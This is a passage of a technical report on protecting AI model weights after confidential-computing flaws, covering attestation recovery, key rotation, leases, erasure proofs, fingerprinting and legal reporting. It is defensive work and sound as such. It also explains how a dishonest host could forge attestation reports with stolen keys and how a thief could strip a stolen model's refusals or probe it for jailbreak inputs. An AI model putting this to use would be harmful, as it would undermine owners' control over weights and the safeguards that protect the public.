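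Recovery works only if the fix raises a version number that goes into the key. AMD's bulletins usually give the number to check. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, on the StackWarp flaw, lists attestation values beside the fixes. For an earlier flaw that let attackers load malicious microcode, AMD set a minimum of hexadecimal 18 for the SEV-SNP firmware on EPYC 7003 processors. SecurityWeek quotes AMD as advising hosts to update the BIOS and reboot for that flaw, after which a confidential virtual machine can confirm the fix from its attestation report.

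A fix does not always raise the version number. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) covers a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the security co-processor. AMD marks this fix with bit 5 of the report's platform information. According to a footnote, the boot loader's version did not change in the EPYC 7003 package. If no other version in that package rose, the signing key also stayed the same. An attacker who controlled an unpatched co-processor could then, in principle, set the bit and sign the report with a valid key. So although the bit is good evidence that an honest host has patched, it is weaker evidence when the host may be dishonest.

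An owner with AMD hosts should therefore take the exact value for each flaw from AMD's bulletin. A BIOS release name emailed by the host isn't a substitute, because the broker can't verify it.

### Graphics processors

A confidential GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, but NVIDIA also signed the firmware that later turned out to be flawed. The verifier therefore relies on its reference values, which list the approved firmware and driver versions.

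GPU recovery starts when NVIDIA releases new firmware and reference values for it. The host then installs the firmware, and the owner adds the new values to its policy. The owner must also remove the old values, or an unpatched GPU will still pass attestation. Teams that maintain these policies have an incentive to leave old values in place, because removing one can stop a customer's service at its next restart.

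*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the standard model of attestation, in which the hardware vendor supplies certificate chains and revocation lists and the software vendor supplies reference values. NVIDIA supplies all of these for its GPUs. Withdrawing a reference value shuts out every GPU with that firmware, while revoking a certificate can shut out a single GPU with a stolen key. Owners should ask NVIDIA whether a GPU's signing key changes when its firmware does. If it doesn't, a key stolen before the update can sign a report that claims the new firmware, and only revoking its certificate would prevent that.

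The CPU has to recover first, because an attacker who can forge its report can borrow a GPU's report from elsewhere, as in TEE.fail.

### Certificates that predate the recovery

A recovery also affects attestation reports that owners keep and reuse as certificates. Imamura proposes using them to certify software and models whose contents stay secret. For example, a developer could run a security benchmark on a model inside a TEE and have the hardware sign the score together with a hash of the weight file. Customers could then check that the model on a host's machine is the one that got the score, without seeing the weights.

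These certificates contain no nonce, because the developer makes each one once and shows it to many customers. Imamura explains that after a recovery, a certificate signed by a machine on a revoked version fails verification, so the developer has to repeat the computation on a recovered machine. For a benchmark, this means running the model on confidential GPUs again.

Certificates that link source code to a finished program can cause more work, because the developer has to build the program again. If the new build differs by even one byte, its measurement does not match that of the program already running on the hosts, and the developer has to deploy the new build everywhere. A reproducible build avoids this redeployment because it gives identical output each time.

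Demanding new certificates is reasonable, because a developer could have used the flaw to forge the old ones. But TEE.fail did not trigger a recovery of the trusted computing base, so there was none to make certificates signed with a stolen key expire. Imamura proposes having a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, run the machines that issue certificates. That removes the developer's physical access, but customers then have to trust the provider's staff.

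### When someone has stolen a signing key

A stolen PCK can remain usable after Intel fixes the flaw that exposed it. Suppose a thief extracts one at version 8, and Intel then fixes the flaw in version 9. Under the 2018 specification, the stolen key's certificate stays valid for about seven years, so reports that rely on it still have a valid signature chain. A strict verifier rejects them because the certificate shows version 8, but a verifier using Intel's standard collateral may accept them for another year.

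Version checks can't detect a key stolen with TEE.fail because the key counts as up to date, so Intel has to revoke each stolen key individually.

Intel has used revocation at least once. TEE.fail had built a bot that produced false reports with a genuine key, and in November 2025 Intel updated its certificate revocation lists to stop them. According to Intel, a verifier should reject the bot's reports if it refreshed its list after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. A verification tool that came with the bot contained an older copy of the list and still accepted the reports. A broker with an old cached list would also accept them.

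Intel can revoke a single key if it knows which one. A public bot reveals this, but a thief who requests one model's weight key and then stops probably won't. Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine key to contact its product security team. The model's owner may be the only one able to notice such misuse.

Intel's post about the bot covers revocation but doesn't explain how an affected machine could get a new key. Elod asked on Intel's forum which procedures Intel supports for replacing a leaked PCK, how long they take, and whether they need a full TCB recovery. The thread had no reply by late November 2025.

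Under Intel's 2018 specification, the PCK depends on the versions of the hardware and of the enclave that holds it, so the next update that raises either version should give the machine a new PCK. A thief who has only the old key can't compute the new one. A TDX module update on its own, like the one in February 2026, probably wouldn't change the PCK, since the specification doesn't tie the key to the module.

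This would also help with second-hand processors, whose earlier owners may have extracted a key before selling them. A host could lock the machine away, then install an update that changes the PCK, and the weights' owner could accept only reports under the new certificate. The machine must be locked away first because anyone who can still attach an interposer can extract the new key too. If the processor already has the newest version, the host would have to wait for another update that changes the PCK. This procedure is inferred from Intel's specification, which does not describe it, so the weights' owner should ask Intel to confirm it before relying on it.

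### Secrets in fuses

No update helps if someone has the chip secret itself. Processors commonly store such secrets in fuses, which the manufacturer writes once and can't rewrite. In the hash-chain example, a thief with the chip secret can compute the key for version 9 as soon as version 9 exists.

In August 2024, a researcher affiliated with the security firm Positive Technologies claimed to have extracted SGX's root provisioning key and root sealing key from a processor's fuses. Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had physical access to their test systems, which lacked current fixes and the write protection that manufacturers should enable. Intel added that they had relied on flaws it had already mitigated, some dating from 2017.

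Intel's reply is reassuring if the machine's operator is honest, but less so if the host wants the weights. Such a host has physical access and can delay updates, so it could extract the secret while the machine is out of date, install every fix, and then sign reports that show the latest version. The claim alone doesn't establish that anyone can do this to a current server processor, but it shows why a machine's latest status can't rule out an earlier extraction.

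Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* is about the key that encrypts the contents of Intel's security fuses. The company's researchers say the flaw is in memory that nobody can reprogram, and conclude that Intel can fix it only in new platforms.

Other designs are easier to repair. For chips that combine ARM processors with programmable logic, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *T-Edge*, consider revocation infeasible if the root secret is in fuses and the designers left no spare ones. If the secret is in battery-backed memory, the party that set up the device can erase the secret and write a new one, perhaps remotely. On a processor without such a provision, the remaining remedy is to revoke the chip's certificates and replace the chip.

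### Flaws and products that get no recovery

A vendor usually doesn't start a recovery for an attack it places outside its threat model. An owner that rejects machines open to the interposer attacks is therefore waiting for new hardware, or for a host it trusts to guard the old hardware.

AMD made an exception in its August 2026 bulletin. It released fixes as an extra layer of defence, although it judged the attack to be outside its threat model because the attack needs physical access. Owners should therefore read a vendor's bulletin even when the vendor has declared the attack out of scope. They should also require any fix themselves, because a vendor that calls it optional is unlikely to make verifiers enforce it.

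A processor can also stop receiving recoveries because of its age. Intel sets two dates for each product. After the first, End of Servicing Updates, Intel no longer provides updates to the broad market, though it may offer extended servicing for a fee. The processor can still get positive attestation results until the second, End of Servicing Lifetime. Between the two dates, an operator who hasn't paid for extended servicing may be unable to get an existing fix.

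The collateral shows only after a delay that a processor has passed either of its two dates. Intel adds the notice INTEL-DOC-10000 at the first TCB recovery after the earlier date, and INTEL-DOC-10001 at the first recovery after the later one. A processor that reached its final date in March 2026, just after the February recovery, would keep its old status until the next recovery. A verifier using the standard collateral would learn of the change a year after that recovery. Keeping its own record of both dates for each host's processor is safer for the owner than waiting for the notice.

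### Checking that a recovery is complete

Before the broker sends a weight key to a recovered machine, the owner can check the following:

1. The machine's report contains the value that marks the fix: a component version on Intel, a firmware version or platform information bit on AMD, a measurement of the new firmware on an NVIDIA GPU.

2. The PCK certificate of an Intel machine matches the new versions, and its platform identifier matches the machine the owner shut out.

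3. The verifier's revocation lists and collateral date from after the recovery, and the collateral has at least the new recovery number.

4. The policy no longer accepts the old firmware. To test this, give the verifier a saved report from an unpatched machine, with the nonce check switched off in a test copy, and confirm that it rejects the report for its version.

5. The confidential virtual machine started after the update, and its report answers a new nonce.

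6. The owner has reissued any build or benchmark certificates from before the recovery.

7. The owner's software has replaced the sealed copies it can reach. The host has stated in writing what it did with its backups.

8. Nobody has reason to think that the machine's signing key or chip secret leaked. If someone does, the new version number doesn't settle the matter, and the machine stays shut out until the vendor has replaced the key or the host has replaced the processor.

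A completed recovery restores trust only in future attestation reports. It doesn't establish what the host did while the flaw was exploitable, and any copy of the weights made during that time still works after the update.

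## Rotating the keys, and why this does not recover the weights

A recovered machine can receive keys again, but they should be new, because someone may have read the old ones before the fix. Rotating a key means putting a new one into service and withdrawing the old one. This protects what the owner encrypts from then on, but it can't make stolen weights secret again, because anyone who already has the encrypted files and the old key can still decrypt them.

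### Which keys to replace

| Key | When to replace it | Cost | What the new key protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight key | A host or thief may have obtained it | Encrypt all the weight files again, send them out and restart the services | The newly encrypted files |
| Wrapping key | Someone may have read it or misused the key management system | Encrypt each weight key again, a few dozen bytes apiece | Weight keys wrapped after the change |
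| Broker credentials | An intruder may have reached the broker or an administrator's computer | New administrator keys and tokens, possibly a new software image | The decision about who gets keys from then on |
| Channel keys | At every key delivery and every start of the virtual machine | A restart, which loads the weights again | Traffic after the change |

A stolen key exposes whatever it encrypts. Someone who has the wrapping key and a copy of the wrapped weight key can decrypt the weight key, so the owner has to replace both keys. A stolen weight key doesn't help anyone find the wrapping key.

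NVIDIA's *Control Plane Operations* describes a working hierarchy of this kind, though it protects API keys and login credentials, not model weights. One master key encrypts a separate key for each namespace (an area set aside for one user or project), and each namespace key encrypts the secrets in that namespace. Replacing the master key means re-encrypting only a handful of short namespace keys.

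A flaw in the host's TEE mainly endangers the weight key and the channel keys, because the confidential virtual machine holds them in memory. The wrapping key can stay inside the key management system, but the flow that NVIDIA describes puts this system on the customer's premises. If the system runs on the same flawed processors, the owner should treat the wrapping key as exposed too.

Broker credentials are easy to overlook because they don't encrypt any weights. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, a design for AMD servers with NVIDIA GPUs, shows the commands an administrator uses to give the broker new policies and secrets. The administrator authenticates these commands with a private key. Anyone who stole this key could approve the measurement of their own program and then request the weight key through the normal process.

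Attestation tokens are another such credential. In the Kubernetes procedure NVIDIA describes, a machine that passes attestation receives a token, which it presents to get the secret. A machine that passed shortly before a disclosure might still have a valid token, so the owner should cancel all outstanding tokens before loading a new weight key. If the software image has the broker's certificate built in, replacing that certificate changes the image's measurement, and the owner has to approve the new measurement.

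Channel keys include the key pair that the TEE generates for each delivery and the session keys between the CPU and the GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. These keys have a limited life even when nothing goes wrong, because the AES-GCM encryption standard restricts how much one key may safely encrypt. In its Hopper release notes, NVIDIA (2024) promises secrecy only up to the standard's limits.

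### What a new wrapping key leaves unchanged

Changing the wrapping key takes seconds and produces a reassuring entry in the audit log. With W for the weight key and K1 and K2 for the old and new wrapping keys, the change looks like this:

```
before:   C = Encrypt(W, weights)     B1 = Encrypt(K1, W)
after:    C = Encrypt(W, weights)     B2 = Encrypt(K2, W)
```

W and C are the same in both lines. A thief who read W from a host's memory needs neither K1 nor K2, because W still decrypts every copy of C, including the host's backups.

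AWS, Amazon's cloud company, warns in the manual for its key management service that rotating a wrapping key neither replaces the data keys beneath it nor re-encrypts any data, and doesn't help if a data key has leaked. In a separate guide, AWS advises against rotating wrapping keys unless a regulation or contract requires it. The service keeps every old version so that old data stay readable, and AWS concludes that rotation adds no security. This advice suits a service designed to keep wrapping keys from getting out. An owner whose wrapping key may have leaked needs a new one and also has to disable the old version, or the system will keep unwrapping B1 for anyone the policy allows.

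Replacing the weight key takes more work because the owner has to re-encrypt all the data. For files in Amazon's S3 storage, AWS says the customer must read and rewrite each object. The new key doesn't protect the weights from someone who has both W and C, because that person already has the model.

A new weight key does help against a thief who has W but not the files, such as someone who got W by sending the broker a forged report. It also helps an honest host whose machine nobody has attacked yet. Once that host deletes the old files, an old sealed copy of W found in a backup can't decrypt anything on its disks. W also can't decrypt a later version of the model if the owner encrypts that version under a different key. If the owner believes every exposed host also had the files, re-encrypting the same weights gains it little, though it still needs a new key to resume service without handing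 out the old one.

### Why recovery comes first

A new weight key sent to a machine that still has the flaw is as exposed as the old one, because the host can extract it the same way. If the fix arrives after the rotation, the owner has to rotate the key again.

After a flaw like TEE.fail, the broker also can't recognise a stolen signing key, as Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes. The new weight key therefore must not be released until the platform has a new signing key and is in custody the owner trusts.

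Much of the work can go on while hosts are still patching, because only the release of the new key has to wait:

1. Replace any exposed broker credentials immediately, before loading the new weight key.

2. Generate the new weight key and encrypt the files on the owner's own machines. Send the encrypted files to the hosts. Without the key they are useless to the hosts, so this step doesn't depend on the state of the TEE.

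3. Wait for each host to complete its recovery, then update the reference values. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires this update before production key release whenever firmware changes.

4. Remove the old software image from the policy. The same appendix tells operators to preserve rollback values when they update an image, which is sensible for ordinary maintenance. After a security failure, those values mustn't remain valid for key release.

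5. Release the new weight key to each machine that passes attestation, in a newly started virtual machine with new channel keys.

6. Retire the old weight key and check that this worked. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test that a retired key is no longer available. A refusal is most informative if an approved machine makes the request, since the broker would have refused an unapproved machine anyway.

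A model owner can avoid keeping the old weight key available for hosts that might still need the old files, because it can encrypt the whole model again. Secret Network did something similar when it sent the old seed to new nodes along with the new one, but it had years of other people's data to keep readable.

### Twenty hosts, one key or twenty

Take an invented owner with a 1 TB model at twenty hosts. It can encrypt the files once under a shared weight key, or encrypt them separately for each host. Assume that the owner encrypts 1 GB per second and each host downloads at 1 Gbit per second:

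```
encrypt one copy:       10^12 bytes / 10^9 bytes per second      =  1,000 s ≈ 17 minutes
encrypt twenty copies:  20 × 1,000 s                             = 20,000 s ≈ 5.6 hours
download one copy:      8 × 10^12 bits / 10^9 bits per second    =  8,000 s ≈ 2.2 hours
```

| | Shared weight key | One weight key per host |
|---|---|---|
| First encryption | 1 TB | 20 TB |
| Rotation after a leak at one host | Encrypt 1 TB, send 20 TB, restart 20 services | Encrypt 1 TB, send 1 TB, restart 1 service |
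| Rotation after a flaw at all twenty | Encrypt 1 TB, send 20 TB, restart 20 services | Encrypt 20 TB, send 20 TB, restart 20 services |
| Files that one stolen key opens | Those at any of the twenty hosts | Those made for one host |
| What the thief then has | The whole model | The whole model |

Separate keys make a leak at one host much easier to deal with, because the response doesn't disrupt the other nineteen customers. This advantage disappears when all twenty hosts have the same flawed processor, as is usual after a hardware disclosure. Separate keys also don't change the odds that at least one host has leaked the model, because all twenty sets of files contain the same weights.

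Both arrangements exist in practice. The FLARE design gives each customer a unique decryption key. Fortanix advertises that an owner can package its weights once and deploy them to any number of enterprises, which suggests that all of them receive the same encrypted files. Packaging once is convenient with hundreds of customers. For twenty, separate keys seem the better choice, since the encryption takes only 5.6 hours.

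This works only if the broker ties each key to one machine's platform identifier. Otherwise a thief who can forge reports could request all twenty keys. Some owners may prefer a simpler arrangement, with one shared weight key and a separate wrapping key for each host. The owner can then easily cut off a single host, but every host still receives the same W, so a leak from any of them has the consequences in the shared column.

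The owner could also encrypt each layer of a model with a different key. *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting weights on small devices, uses one key each time a model is loaded, but proposes deriving a separate key for each layer so that a stolen key would decrypt only that layer. However, a host serving the whole model needs every layer, so someone who can read all of its memory can collect all the keys, or take the key they are derived from.

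### Why revocation can't reach a copy

The case that rotation can't recover stolen weights rests on two premises:

1. Revoking a key changes only how the broker answers later requests.
2. Weights work for whoever has them, without anyone's consent.

If both are true, nothing the broker does can remove a stolen copy or stop it from working.

NVIDIA's documents support the first premise. According to its acceptance tests, decryption fails during boot or startup after a model provider disables a key. Its change-control appendix describes emergency disablement as stopping key release. Neither document describes an effect on a key that a machine has already received. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* adds that attestation is typically a one-time event at startup. Disabling a key therefore doesn't stop a running service unless the owner has built in a further check.

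Fortanix claims on its product page that the slightest deviation from the verified attestation causes the key to be revoked and the workload to be terminated. That is possible if the software attests repeatedly, as the FLARE design also proposes. But the termination affects only the copy that this software is running, and not a thief's copy on another machine, which isn't connected to Fortanix's service.

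Models with published weights are good evidence for the second premise. Microsoft and NVIDIA say in a joint paper, reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that organisations holding the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". A processor runs the weights the same way for a thief as for these permitted users. A thief does need suitable hardware, which is expensive for the largest models, and may face legal action.

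An owner might try to make the second premise false by building a model that needs a key to work properly. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes a method called ADALOC, in which a small set of the model's most influential weights serves as the access key. The model performs badly without them, so an enclave needs to protect only that small part. This helps against someone who has only the remaining weights, but the key is part of the model, so someone who also obtains it has the complete working network. The flaws discussed here expose what is inside the TEE, and a smaller secret is quicker to steal. The paper assumes that the channel storing the key is trustworthy, and lists revocation after a compromise of the access channel as an open problem.

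### Passwords, certificates and discs

Revocation works well for a password because the password is useless once the service that checks it accepts only a new one. Revoking a certificate works similarly, although every verifier has to check a current revocation list. This is why Intel could disarm the TEE.fail bot.

Attestation keys and weight keys need different treatment after a theft, even though both leaked from the same machine. A stolen attestation key is useful only while some verifier accepts its signatures. A thief who has a weight key and the encrypted weights can decrypt them offline, without a verifier's approval.

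The encryption of Blu-ray films is a closer comparison, because its designers planned for leaked keys. Under the scheme, called AACS, each disc carries data that a licensed player combines with its own secret keys to compute the film's key. If a player's keys leak, the scheme's administrators can change the data on later discs so that the leaked keys don't open them. The leaked keys still open earlier discs. A film that someone has already decrypted is an ordinary video file, which plays without any keys.

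The same limit would apply to the keys that researchers obtained from PowerDVD for AACS2, the version for ultra-high-definition discs. Revocation still protects a studio's next film, but it protects a model only if the owner hasn't yet sent it to an exposed host.

### Leases

The broker can still influence some copies after it has released the key. If the software in the TEE must regularly renew a time-limited permission to continue, called a lease, the broker can refuse to renew it, and the software can then delete what it holds.

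The Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard from the confidential computing company OPAQUE, includes leases on the authorisation to run a model. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by an OPAQUE executive in September 2026, explains that the software must renew this authorisation at set intervals or stop serving the model and wipe the key. This closes part of the gap left by attestation at startup, because an honest host that loses its connection to the broker doesn't keep running the model indefinitely. However, a long broker outage stops every customer's service.

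The software has to wipe the weights as well as the key, because deleting the 32-byte key from the virtual machine leaves a terabyte of weights in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026), which studies how serving software arranges models in GPU memory, notes that common frameworks keep the weights there persistently in large contiguous blocks.

Suppose a host received the key on 1 March, and its lease ended on 31 March with everything wiped. In May, researchers disclose a flaw in the host's processor. The lease has protected the weights if all of the following are true:

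- Nobody at that host could use the flaw before the wipe on 31 March.
- No sealed copy of the key remained on the host's disk or in a backup.
- The host has no recording from March that it can now decrypt.
- The owner didn't later send the same weight key to another machine with the flaw.

An owner can do something about most of these conditions, but has no control over the first. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* says that model keys must stay out of storage the host can see, which on a strict reading rules out sealed copies. Separate weight keys help with the last condition, because a shared key is still at risk if one host's lease ended in March but nineteen other hosts still hold the key in May.

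### Forward secrecy and recorded deliveries

Whether the host can decrypt a recording from March depends on whether the key delivery had forward secrecy, meaning that someone who later steals the parties' long-term keys still can't decrypt it. The release procedure described earlier already uses a new key pair for each delivery. The broker encrypts W to the public key, P, and sends the resulting package, D. For forward secrecy, the TEE must also erase the private key, p, after opening D.

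The host can record D in March and keep it for years. If the host extracts the attestation key in May, it can sign false reports from then on, but it can't decrypt D. The attestation key was used only to authenticate P, not to encrypt anything. Decrypting D requires p, which no longer exists.

This protection disappears if the software reuses one key pair, or seals p on the disk to restart faster. An attacker who broke the seal in May could then recover p and decrypt the recording from March. The Weight Custody Manifest ties a temporary transport key to each attestation, as forward secrecy requires. The owner still has to check that the software erases the private half, because specifying an ephemeral key doesn't guarantee that it is erased.

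A new key on one side of the exchange isn't enough. SGX.Fail explains how users of Secret Network encrypted their messages. Each user picked a new secret number *a* for a message, but every enclave in the network used the same secret number *b*. With G as a fixed public point on an elliptic curve, a structure on which multiplying is easy and reversing it is impractical:

```
sent with the message:        A = a × G
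network's fixed public key:   B = b × G
message key from:             a × B  =  b × A
```

The user could delete *a* right away, but anyone who obtained *b* could still take A from the public blockchain and compute the key of any past message. A broker that sends weight keys to a host's permanent public key would leave its recorded deliveries open to the same attack.

Forward secrecy protects only the delivery. If the host read W from memory while the model was running, it doesn't need the recording.

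### When the TEE that enforces a lease has failed

A lease is an instruction to a program, and the owner relies on the TEE to ensure that the right program runs undisturbed. If the host can read the virtual machine's memory, it can copy W on the first day of the lease. The software still wipes its own copy on schedule and the broker records that the lease ended properly, but the host keeps the copy it made. If the host can forge a measurement, it can get the key released to a program that does not enforce the lease.

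The software also needs to know when the lease has run out. The Agentic AI Foundation's article says operators must connect the lease to a suitable time source. If the software takes the time from the host, a dishonest host can slow the clock.

So leases bind only honest hosts and dishonest hosts whose TEE still works, and in both cases the weights were already fairly safe. But a lease does reduce the number of machines holding a key on the day someone finds a flaw, and that alone makes short leases worth having.

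### Remote wiping and proofs of erasure

After a disclosure, an owner may want more than a host's word that it has deleted the weights. The owner could send a wipe command and ask the TEE to sign a confirmation, but that confirmation is only as trustworthy as the TEE that signed it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's article, a change of state in a Python program also can't establish that a production system has cleared its memory.

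Some proofs of erasure don't depend on a TEE. Suppose a device has exactly 1 TB of memory. The owner sends it 1 TB of random data, then a single-use random number, and asks for a hash of the two together. To answer correctly, the device has to store all the random data, which leaves no room for the old contents.

This works for a sealed device of known size that has no access to another computer. A host's server doesn't meet those conditions, because the host can attach another disk for the random data or copy the weights elsewhere before the test. Even a perfect result would show only what was in one machine's memory at one time. Copies of the weight key are even harder to rule out, because the key is 32 bytes long and somebody could write it on paper as 64 hexadecimal digits.

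Proofs of erasure are still somewhat useful when a contract ends normally, because they can reveal a server that an administrator forgot to erase. But a malicious host can pass the same test after moving its copy of the weights elsewhere.

### New weights

An owner could also train or release a better model to make the stolen one less appealing. This may reduce the commercial damage considerably, and whether the expense is justified depends on how likely a loss is. But the stolen copy remains as capable as before, and its holder can still run it, remove its safety behaviour and adapt it to new purposes.

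The new model also has to differ enough from the old one. If the owner only fine-tunes the old weights, the thief already has most of the product and can fine-tune it too. ADALOC, for example, confines every authorised update to the small access key, so a thief with a complete old copy would need only the updated key to have the new version.

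## Deciding what to do about weights that may be out

New keys protect future releases, but the owner still has to decide what to do about a stolen copy that may exist. The owner can bear the expense of acting as if the weights were stolen, or carry on as before and accept the risk. Waiting for proof amounts to the second choice, because a careful thief may leave none.

### A rule for acting without proof

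```
act if   C < p × H

C = cost of the measure
p = chance that someone has copied the weights
H = harm the measure would prevent if someone has
```

The owner should assess each measure separately. A measure is worth its cost, C, if the chance that the weights have been stolen is greater than C divided by H, the harm the measure would prevent if they have been. H is smaller than the total harm of a theft because no measure removes the stolen copy.

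Take again the invented owner with twenty hosts, who put the chance of a copy at 18% before looking at the evidence. It is considering two measures, and all the amounts are invented:

- **Replacing the model.** Bringing the successor forward costs $30 million. If there is a stolen copy, the owner expects cheap imitations of its service to cost it $50 million a month for four months, after which free models will have caught up anyway. The successor would prevent all of that loss, so H is $200 million.
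- **Warning customers and the government.** This costs $0.3 million. If there is a stolen copy, the owner sees a 1% chance that someone uses it to cause $10 billion of damage, and thinks an early warning would prevent a fifth of that. H is 0.01 × $10 billion × 0.2, or $20 million.

| Chance of a copy | Replace, at $30 million | Warn, at $0.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 18%: the logs could not have shown a theft | Prevents $36 million on average: act | Prevents $3.6 million: act |
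| 10%: clean logs that would have shown half of all thefts | $20 million: don't act | $2 million: act |
| 2%: clean logs that would have shown 90% of thefts | $4 million: don't act | $0.4 million: act |

Under the rule, replacing the model is worthwhile if the chance of a copy is above 15%, and the warning is worthwhile if it is above 1.5%. The owner's estimate of 18% came from a guess that each host had a 1% chance of having used the flaw. A guess of 0.8% would have put the chance of a copy at 14.8%, too low to justify replacing the model. Nobody can judge a host precisely enough to choose between 1% and 0.8%, so the owner can't use the rule to settle a decision this close to break-even.

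It does show which decisions are clear. The warning is worth sending even if the 18% is ten times too high. Before deciding on the replacement, the owner could pay for work that might change the estimate, such as a forensic examination of the few hosts with the best opportunity to copy the weights. It could also prepare the successor without yet committing to release it early.

Most of the $10 billion of damage would fall on people who have no contract with the owner. An owner that counts only its own losses might therefore skip the warning. It should count the damage to others, but it has a financial reason not to, which is a good argument for making some reports compulsory.

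### What a thief gets and what stays behind

A thief with the plaintext weights can run the model without limits on use and give it to others. A dishonest host is especially well placed to run it, because the host already has the machine the owner meant the model to run on and can usually read the software that loads the model.

Many of a commercial model's safeguards are outside its weights. Developers usually screen prompts and answers with classifiers, separate models trained to spot dangerous requests. They also monitor how customers use the service and ban those who misuse it. None of this applies to a stolen copy. Even if the owner shipped its classifiers with the model, the thief doesn't have to run them.

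The model's trained refusals come with the weights, but a thief can weaken them with further training. Research in 2025 and 2026 continued to find that modest fine-tuning is enough. Knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data is harder to add. An owner should therefore estimate potential misuse from what the model can do with its refusals removed, not from how it behaves in the product.

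The thief lacks the training data and code, and the owner's future updates and support staff. These gaps are serious for a business that wants a dependable service, but they matter much less to someone who wants to use the model for one attack.

A stolen copy also puts customers of the original model at risk. An attacker who has the weights can search systematically for inputs that make the model ignore its instructions, without the owner noticing, and then use those inputs against the live service. Replacing the model reduces this risk only if the new model differs enough that the same inputs fail.

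### How fast the value fades

The four-month figure in the example comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It compared the best closed models with the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Since January 2026, the open models have trailed by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025.

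If that pace continues, a customer who might have bought access to a stolen frontier model will be able to download a model about as capable, legally and for free, four months after the original launched. Because those four months run from the launch rather than the theft, replacing the hypothetical owner's model after it had been on sale for two months would save only $100 million, and the break-even chance would rise from 15% to 30%.

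The lag also depends on what customers want the model for. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. An owner whose customers pay mainly for cyber work could lose $350 million over seven months, so replacing the model would be worthwhile if the chance that the weights are out is above about 9%. These lags are measured by test scores, though, and customers may stay with a supplier for other reasons, such as reliability.

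Misuse risk may not fade at the same rate as commercial value. Once an open model finds software flaws equally well, and its safeguards are as easy to remove, the stolen copy adds little to what attackers can already do. In the meantime, defenders can repair the flaws that the stolen model would find. But developers of open models may leave dangerous biology out of their training data, and a stolen model that learned it could then remain the most useful one for a weapon-maker long after it has lost its commercial value. Better fine-tuning methods and cheaper hardware could even make an old copy more dangerous.

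The owner should therefore estimate commercial loss and misuse risk separately. It can lower the commercial estimate each month, but it should lower the misuse estimate only when an open model matches the stolen one in the dangerous capability in question, or when defences have improved.

### Tracing a leaked copy

If a copy turns up, the owner can trace it to a host only if each host received slightly different weights, a technique called fingerprinting. An owner that sent identical weights to all twenty hosts can't add fingerprints afterward.

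One kind of fingerprint is a pattern of tiny changes to the weights. Five bits are enough to tell twenty hosts apart, and the owner can repeat them across millions of weights so that the pattern is still readable after some damage. The owner needs the suspect file to read it. The other kind is a planted response: the owner trains each host's copy to give an odd answer to a secret prompt, and can then test a suspect service by sending it prompts.

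In tests on open models, some planted responses survived ordinary fine-tuning, but attackers who set out to remove or suppress them often succeeded. A thief who trains a new model on the stolen model's answers would lose any pattern in the weights, and probably most planted responses, since the thief would not have asked the secret prompts. Two dishonest hosts could compare their files and see where the weights differ.

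A fingerprint can also point to the wrong party. If a thief used a stolen attestation key to pose as host 7, the owner would have given the thief host 7's version, and that copy would later appear to incriminate an innocent customer. Before accusing anyone, the owner should check whether the flaw allowed forged reports.

Fingerprinting requires a separate encrypted file for each host, and each version has its own hash. A benchmark certificate tied to one weight file's hash therefore doesn't cover the others.

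Das (2026) notes in *Beyond Attestation*, an individual's internet draft with no official standing, that watermarking and audits can support attribution but have a different role once the information has escaped. A fingerprint may help the owner win a lawsuit, and hosts who know about it may be more careful. But if the thief uses the copy privately, the owner has nothing to test, so finding no matching copy online is weak evidence that nobody took one.

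### Contracts and trade secrets

A possible theft is a poor basis for a lawsuit, because the owner has to show that a particular party took or misused the weights. In the meantime, any contractual rights to inspect machines and demand records are more useful, because the owner can use them without accusing anyone.

Repairing a host can destroy evidence. Restarting the machine clears its memory, and deleting sealed copies removes files that an examiner might want. For most hosts, the repair should still come first. If the owner has specific grounds to suspect a host, it is better to stop the service, have an independent examiner copy the disks and firmware, and only then update the machine.

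Model weights can be a trade secret, but US and EU law protect a trade secret only if its holder took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Encrypting the weights and requiring attestation should help to show this. If the holder keeps sending the weight key to machines with a publicly known flaw, a defendant could easily argue that its precautions were not reasonable. US federal law generally gives the owner three years to sue, starting when the owner discovered the theft or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. A defendant might argue that a public hardware disclosure should have prompted the owner to investigate, which is another reason to record what the owner investigated and when.

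A court can order a known company to stop using the weights and pay damages. It can do much less about a thief who is anonymous or in a country that won't cooperate. If someone publishes the weights, the secret may effectively be lost, and pursuing everyone who downloads them is hopeless. Legal claims therefore reduce the commercial harm from rivals who want to operate openly, but add little protection against criminals and foreign intelligence services.

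### Whether a possible theft triggers a report

Developers of the largest models have legal reporting duties, but the main ones are narrower than "report stolen weights".

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the text, unauthorized access to the weights or their exfiltration counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A theft that has hurt nobody doesn't meet this definition, even if the developer can prove the theft happened.

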